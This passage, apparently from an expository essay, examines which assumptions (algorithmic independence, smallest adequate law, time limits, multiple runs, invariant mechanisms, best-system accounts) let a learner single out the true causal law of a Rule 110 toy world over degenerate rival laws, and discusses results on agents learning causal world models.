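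Meulemans and colleagues consider this an advantage. Suppose two copies of an AI system each have to decide whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention will defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to decide as it does, so it can expect a better result from cooperating. They also show that a prior favouring short programs leads to such reasoning, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

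This is consistent with the lesson of the two boxes, because the correlation between the two copies is real. In the two-box case, the forecaster wrongly applied a model of the expert's choices to its own choices. An agent with an accurate model of itself would expect to pick a box by tossing a coin, and would learn nothing about the prize from the result.

The convergence guarantee requires the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is difficult to meet because the true universe contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets the hypotheses include agents of the same kind.

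To learn dynamics, however, the embedded agent needs to predict what would happen if something were changed from outside. If somebody changed one copy's move this way, the other copy's move would stay the same, but the agent's forecast given its own cooperation doesn't describe that case. Another difficulty arises when the agent can predict its own actions almost perfectly. The action it is about to reject then has a tiny probability, and what it expects after that action depends on the few hypotheses in which it would have taken it. The flipped cell in the toy world's record raised the same difficulty, since M had to account for how the change came about before it could predict what followed.

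### What success under interventions implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes the best decision under a large enough set of interventions. By this they mean that we can reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

For example, suppose an agent has to guess the bit Y. With probability q, somebody sets the bit X to 1, and otherwise somebody sets Y to 0. The agent knows q but not which happened. It should guess 1 only if q times the probability that Y is 1 after X is set to 1 exceeds one half. If X causes Y, that probability is 0.9, and the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.56. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5, and the best guess stays 0 for any q below 1. By raising q slowly and watching whether and when the guess changes, we learn which way the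 causation runs and how strong it is.

The agent needn't be perfect. If its chance of guessing correctly is within 5 percentage points of the best possible, it could switch anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.58. We would then estimate the probability as between 0.86 and 0.95, still far from 0.5. Richens and Everitt prove that when the shortfall is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. They also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden bits each. Conversely, they show that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

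The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment consists of finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and has no causal loops. The variables include every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent knows which intervention it faces, and does well under all local interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to 1 or flipping it.
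- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which its success depends.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. The set of environments whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 also has measure zero, and it includes Rule 110, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result for the toy world.

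The last assumption in the list holds for someone who bets on the weather, but not for the engineer, whose valve changes the plant. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title states the result without this restriction. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which Richens also co-wrote, similarly argues that agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend this result to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance.

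All these results assume an agent that already succeeds under interventions, which takes more than forecasting one history well. An agent that guesses Y well under every intervention can't have learned the direction of causation from passive records of X and Y alone. It must also have used experiments or an assumption that happened to be true.

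## Assumptions that could single out the true laws

When nobody can run the experiment, a learner can rely only on an assumption. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several that might separate true laws from degenerate ones. We can test these assumptions in the toy world because we know its true law is Rule 110. A good assumption should favor Rule 110 over the printing law, the idle law and the universal machine.

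### Laws and initial conditions that share no information

Two strings share information if we can describe them together in fewer bits than separately. Their algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits saved:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Two copies of the same random row share 100 bits. Two rows from separate coin tosses share almost nothing.

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, postulate that an initial state s and the mechanism M that acts on it share no information, up to a constant, if s was prepared without using information about M. The coin flips that set the first row of the ring don't depend on Rule 110, and the chance that they produce a row sharing ten or more bits with the law is roughly one in a thousand. An engineer could break the independence by using her knowledge of Rule 110 to choose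 a first row that makes it draw a particular picture.

The postulate has a consequence that resembles the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose the law D is one-to-one, so that we can also run it backwards. Then K(D(s)) is at least K(s), up to a constant. The proof takes three steps, where "given D" means that we already have the shortest program for D:

1. Because s and D share no information, knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s, so K(s) = K(s given D).
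2. Anyone who knows D can compute D(s) from s and s from D(s), so K(s given D) = K(D(s) given D).
3. Extra information never makes a description longer, so K(D(s) given D) ≤ K(D(s)).

If we treat K as the entropy of a state, as the physicist Charles Bennett proposed, entropy can't fall. For example, a gas that fills a block of 20 by 30 cells in the corner of a grid takes about 9 bits to describe. A scattered gas with no such short description can't gather in the corner unless its starting state contained information about the law. (Under Rule 110 two rows can have the same successor, so the theorem doesn't cover the toy world, although the postulate does.)

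The same idea can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose particles arrive evenly spread over heights x between 0 and 1, bounce off an uneven wall and return at height y = x². The returning particles have density 1/(2√y), so they crowd together near 0. If y caused x instead, the mechanism would be x = √y, whose slope is also 1/(2√y). The cause would then be concentrated exactly where the mechanism is steepest, which is a suspicious coincidence if the cause's distribution and the mechanism are independent. Here the formulas are so short that the coincidence amounts to only a few bits, but with a jagged wall it could amount to thousands.

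Janzing and Schölkopf extended this reasoning to many variables in 2010, as Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) recount in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. Under Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition, the shortest description of all the variables together is as long as the sum of the shortest descriptions of each variable given its direct causes in the true causal graph. This condition doesn't always determine which variable is the cause. For the two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, both directions consist of a fair coin and a 10 per cent error rate, which share no information in either direction.

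All three degenerate pairs pass the independence test. Two strings can't share more information than the simpler of them contains, and each of these pairs has one part that contains almost none. The printing law's initial condition is empty, and the idle law and the universal machine take only 10 bits each.

In fact, any pair that is nearly as short as possible must pass. Since D and I together produce the history H, K(D, I) can't be smaller than K(H), up to a constant, and so

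I(D : I) ≤ K(D) + K(I) − K(H).

A pair within 10 bits of the minimum, such as the one that stores half of the first row in the law, therefore shares at most about 10 bits. We can easily write the postulate into either prior by describing the law and the initial condition separately, because any shared bits then count twice. But this only penalises pairs that are already too long. Like the true pair, many false pairs have a law and an initial condition that are independent.

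### The smallest adequate law

A stricter test is based on how a description divides its bits between the two parts. In the 1970s, Andrei Kolmogorov suggested describing a string x by first describing a set that contains it and then saying which member it is. His structure function gives, for each k, the logarithm of the size of the smallest set containing x that we can describe in k bits. For the automaton, the set of all strings of 100,000 bits takes very few bits to describe, but we then need 100,000 bits to say which member we mean. The set of all histories of Rule 110 takes 208 bits to describe, and we then need 100 bits to identify the member.

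*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* proves that, at every limit on k, the shortest two-part description always gives the best explanation among the permitted models, in a precise sense. The models can also be functions instead of sets. *Meaningful Information* gives the example of astronomical data, where the function contains the laws of gravity and its input accounts for the errors of measurement. The sophistication of x is then

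the minimum of K(f) over all functions f with f(d) = x and K(f) + length(d) ≈ K(x).

In our terms, we choose the smallest law for which the combined length of the law and the initial condition, written out bit by bit, is close to the minimum. The table includes the degenerate pairs and two others.

| Law | Length of the law | Initial condition, written out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 208 | 100 | 308 |
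| Printing law | 318 | 0 | 318 |
| Idle law | 10 | 100,000 | 100,010 |
| Universal machine | 10 | 308 | 318 |
| Universal machine with a time limit | 25 | 308 | 333 |
| Any rule for three neighbouring cells | 200 | 108 | 308 |

The idle law fails because its initial condition is the entire history, which now has to be written out in full. The printing law's total is close to the minimum, but the law is 110 bits longer than Rule 110, so it isn't the smallest adequate law. But the smallest adequate law is the universal machine, which is far smaller than any other law with a total near the minimum.

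*Meaningful Information* allows only total functions, which give an output for every input. This excludes the universal machine, because some programs never stop. The measure is then no longer trivial, since some strings of n bits have a smallest adequate function that is almost n bits long.

But a machine that runs its input for at most 2^30 steps and then stops is total, and 2^30 steps is more than enough to print the automaton's history. If the time limit adds 15 bits, the total is 333, or 25 above the minimum. The theory ignores constants, so we can't use it to decide whether 25 bits is too many. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) shows that the problem is general. Unless a string contains a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, its structure function is flat, so no model stands out. The paper concludes that two-part codes need further limits on the permitted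 models. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, go further and suggest that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

The last row of the table shows a milder problem. The eight bits of the rule table take up the same space in the law as in the initial condition, so choosing the smallest law puts them in the initial condition. The test therefore classifies a constant of nature as a starting value. The answers about flipped cells are still correct, because flipping a cell doesn't change the rule table.

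It does worse if the first row is simple. In the ring of a million cells that starts with the digits of π, writing out the first row takes a million bits, while a printing law that computes π takes about 318 bits. Only laws that contain instructions for computing π, such as the printing law, then come near the minimum.

### Saying what a state is

We can repair most of this by specifying the form of the law. Suppose the law has to turn any row of 100 cells into another row of 100 cells, in the same way at every step, and the initial condition has to be a row. The universal machine's 308-bit program then doesn't fit in the initial condition. The printing law can't use the row number, so it has to match each recorded row and return its successor. For this it needs its own copy of the first row in addition to the initial condition, so its total is more than 100 bits above Rule 110's, instead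 of 10 bits above. The same restriction works for the ring that starts with π.

This is close to Shah's exception, a law that applies whatever state the world is in. It doesn't rule out laws with rare exceptions, such as the one for 01010, but those are longer than the plain law. The bigger problem is that somebody has to specify which bits make up a state. With a complete record of the ring, that only requires saying where each row begins, but when an engineer sees only a gauge, most of the state isn't in the record.

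We could write the preference for small laws into the Solomonoff prior by giving each pair the weight 2^(−2K(D) − length(I)), which counts the law twice and the initial condition once. Rule 110 then gets the weight 2^(−516), so the forecaster could lose up to 516 bits on the history instead of 308, which is still little for a record of 100,000 bits. Without the restriction on states, though, the universal machine would get the much larger weight 2^(−328), and counting the law twice would make things worse.

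### A limit on computing time

Charging for time may also help against the universal machine, if we measure the right time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a two-part code for learners with limited computing power. As *Compositional Objectives* (2026) states it, the task is to find the probabilistic program P, among those that respect a time limit T, with the smallest value of

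length(P) + the expected value of −log2(probability that P gives the data).

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. It measures how much structure such a learner can extract.

Suppose the limit covers the time to compute the probability of the record as well as the time to print it. Computing the probability is easy for Rule 110 with a random first row. We check that every row follows from the one before, and if it does, the probability is 2^(−100). For a universal machine fed with coin tosses, we would have to find the programs that print the record, and the only known general method is to try about 2^308 programs.

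Even the mild logarithmic penalty of a speed prior would then add over 300 bits for the universal machine, compared with 17 for Rule 110. The printing law would not incur this penalty because it gives the record probability 1, so we would also need the preference for small laws.

But true laws can also fail such a test. If most of the ring is hidden, computing the probability of what one observer sees may require summing over an enormous number of possible first rows. A learner with limited time may also learn something other than the law. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which small patterns move about and collide. A learner that can't simulate every cell would do best to learn the kinds of pattern and how they behave. That would help it predict the effect of moving a pattern, but perhaps not the effect of flipping a single cell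 inside it.

### One law, many histories

Suppose the learner now gets a hundred histories instead of one, each from a different ring. The rings all follow Rule 110 but start from different random rows. We take the first observed row of each run as its initial condition, and the law has to produce the other 999 rows.

The idle law returns the first row and gets no further. The universal machine runs the first row as a program, which almost certainly won't print the rest. The printing law ignores the first row, so it has to store each one again inside the law, at 100 bits per run. After a hundred runs it is about 10,000 bits longer than Rule 110. If we hold back some runs as a test, the printing law has nothing stored for them and fails immediately. (The first rows have to be irregular. If they followed a simple sequence, the printing law could contain the recipe.)

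We can write this into either prior by treating the first row as an input, as AIXI does with freely chosen actions. The prior then predicts the later rows given the first one. This approach needs no measure of sophistication or new penalty.

New runs test a law only on the kinds of first row they contain. A law that goes wrong for one first row in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 new runs, but one that goes wrong for one first row in a billion will almost certainly survive. No number of new runs can rule out the 01010 exception, because it applies only after the first row, where Rule 110 never produces that pattern.

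We could rule it out by assuming that the law treats the first row like every other. About nine in ten random rows contain 01010, so a few runs would be enough, and the first row of the original history would probably be enough by itself. Under this assumption, a single history of 1,000 rows also counts as 999 short ones. Physicists have only one universe, but they make a similar assumption when they treat every falling stone as a new run of the same law. They have to decide which parts of the world are isolated enough to count as separate runs, and observe how each run started.

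### Mechanisms that stay the same

Researchers in causal learning use a related assumption when the data come from several environments. Wendong and colleagues give the example of health and sleep in different countries. Suppose good health (X = 1) leads to good sleep (Y = 1) in 90 per cent of cases, poor health leads to good sleep in 10 per cent, and countries differ only in how common good health is.

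| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Good sleep, given good health | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Good sleep, given poor health | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Good sleep | 50% | 26% | 74% |
| Good health, given good sleep | 90% | 69% | 97% |
| Good health, given poor sleep | 10% | 3% | 31% |

The first three rows of figures describe the data with health as the cause, and the last three describe the same data with sleep as the cause. With health as the cause, we store the two middle figures once and add one figure for each country, which makes 12 figures for ten countries. With sleep as the cause, all three figures change from country to country, so we store 30. If each figure takes 10 bits, the true direction, from health to sleep, saves 180 bits.

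Country A alone has the same figures as the two bits X and Y, for which the mixture gave 70 per cent. With data from ten countries, the mixture would give an answer close to the correct 90 per cent.

On a universal machine the comparison is less clear, because a program could store the 12 figures and compute the other 30 from them. Whether health or sleep is the cause in that program depends on how we interpret it. Wendong and colleagues avoid this problem by using restricted machines that build a distribution from separate mechanisms and can reuse a mechanism in several environments. They prove that, for some of these machines, reusing mechanisms shortens the code when only a small share of the available mechanisms is in use.

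Their experiments with artificial data show that the method can also share mechanisms too widely across environments. In one experiment, X caused Y in five environments, with ten samples from each, and the shortest description used fewer mechanisms than had produced the data. In another, with ten environments, the shortest description used more mechanisms as the number of samples grew.

The approach assumes that few mechanisms differ between environments. If someone had intervened separately on health and sleep in each country, the constant 90 per cent would be a coincidence. Wendong and colleagues don't claim to recover the true causes in such cases. They call the relation they find "algorithmic causality", a property of the chosen program rather than the data, and they place it on the lowest layer of Pearl's hierarchy, with observations. They also argue that with unlimited data the model's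 length stops mattering and the usual ambiguity returns.

### Laws as the best summary

On the philosopher David Lewis's best-system account, the laws of nature are the axioms of the true summary of the world that best balances simplicity and strength (how informative it is). *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen, 2022) gives a version of the account that also weighs how well the summary fits the world and how natural its concepts are. The summary covers the whole history of the world, including the parts nobody observes.

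In the toy world, we can measure strength by how many bits it takes to pick out the actual history once we know the law. That number is 0 for the printing law, 100 for Rule 110, 308 for the universal machine and 100,000 for the idle law. Now let each bit in the law count as much as λ bits of this remainder, and look for the law with the lowest score:

score = λ × length of the law + bits needed to pick out the history.

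Rule 110 beats the printing law if λ is above 0.91, and it beats the universal machine if λ is below 1.05. It beats the law that allows any rule for three neighbouring cells only if λ is below 1. With a random first row of a million cells, the lower limit rises to 0.99999. So there is an exchange rate that selects Rule 110, but we would have to set it very precisely unless we also restrict what counts as a law.

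The account also depends on the language in which theories are stated. Lewis saw that we could invent a predicate F that applies only to things in worlds where our favourite theory holds. "Everything is F" would then be both very simple and very strong. The equivalent in the toy world is a universal machine with a one-bit instruction for printing this particular history. Lewis's remedy was to allow only predicates that refer to perfectly natural properties, while Chen's version allows degrees of naturalness. To build either version into a prior, we would need a definition of "natural". Defenders of the Solomonoff prior also need one for their choice of machine.

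If Lewis is right, laws are only summaries, so a history that Rule 110 summarises best has Rule 110 as its law, and the printing law isn't a rival hypothesis about the toy world. On the opposing view, which Chen has defended with Sheldon Goldstein, laws are additional facts that constrain what can happen. The printing law could then be the real one, and the record would look the same.

Chen argues that both sides need the further principle that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. Chen's reason is that nobody has access to the whole history of the world. Even the learner in the toy world, who knows every cell up to row 1,000, doesn't know row 1,001.

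Chen's principle is worded in terms of which statement is the law, so it doesn't imply that simpler statements are always more likely to be true. "The history follows Rule 110" is simpler than "the history follows Rule 110 or consists entirely of 1s", but it can't be more likely to be true, because the second statement is true whenever the first is. The first can still be more likely to be the law.

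One of Chen's examples resembles the pairs that move part of the first row into the law. Electromagnetism normally has short laws and a field that varies from place to place. We could instead say that only particles exist, and write the exact value of the field at every place and time into the law. Both theories fit all our evidence, but the particles-only theory has an enormously complicated law. Chen's principle favours the theory with short laws, as it favours a 208-bit law over a 258-bit law that contains half of the first row.

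It similarly counts against the printing law, as long as the initial condition is complex. Chen also describes a world whose matter is arranged like the Mandelbrot set, an intricate pattern that follows from a one-line formula. The law of that world is very simple and permits only one history. It is a printing law, and by Chen's standard it is also the correct law. It doesn't specify what would have followed from a different starting state.

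The idle law and the universal machine are simpler than Rule 110, so simplicity alone would favour them. Chen excludes such cases with the condition "other things being equal", because informativeness counts too. Chen holds that we can weigh simplicity against informativeness only by judgement. Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, also argue against using simplicity as the only intrinsic criterion. Their example is rival accounts of quantum mechanics that we can't choose between on the evidence.

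Chen defends the principle without deriving it from anything more basic. The argument is that science depends on induction, that nobody can justify induction without circularity, and that expecting simple laws is the best starting assumption available. Chen finds the common alternative, assuming that nature is uniform, empty. The law "F = ma until time t, and a strange formula afterwards" also applies uniformly to all of space and time, and we reject it because it is complicated.

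The double penalty on laws is one way to build this principle into a prior. Observations would never correct the prior's choice among laws that fit every record equally well. If the printing law governed the toy world, someone following Chen's principle would predict every row correctly but be wrong about what would happen if a cell were flipped. Chen accepts this risk because a realist about laws has to allow that even fully rational scientists can be wrong about them.
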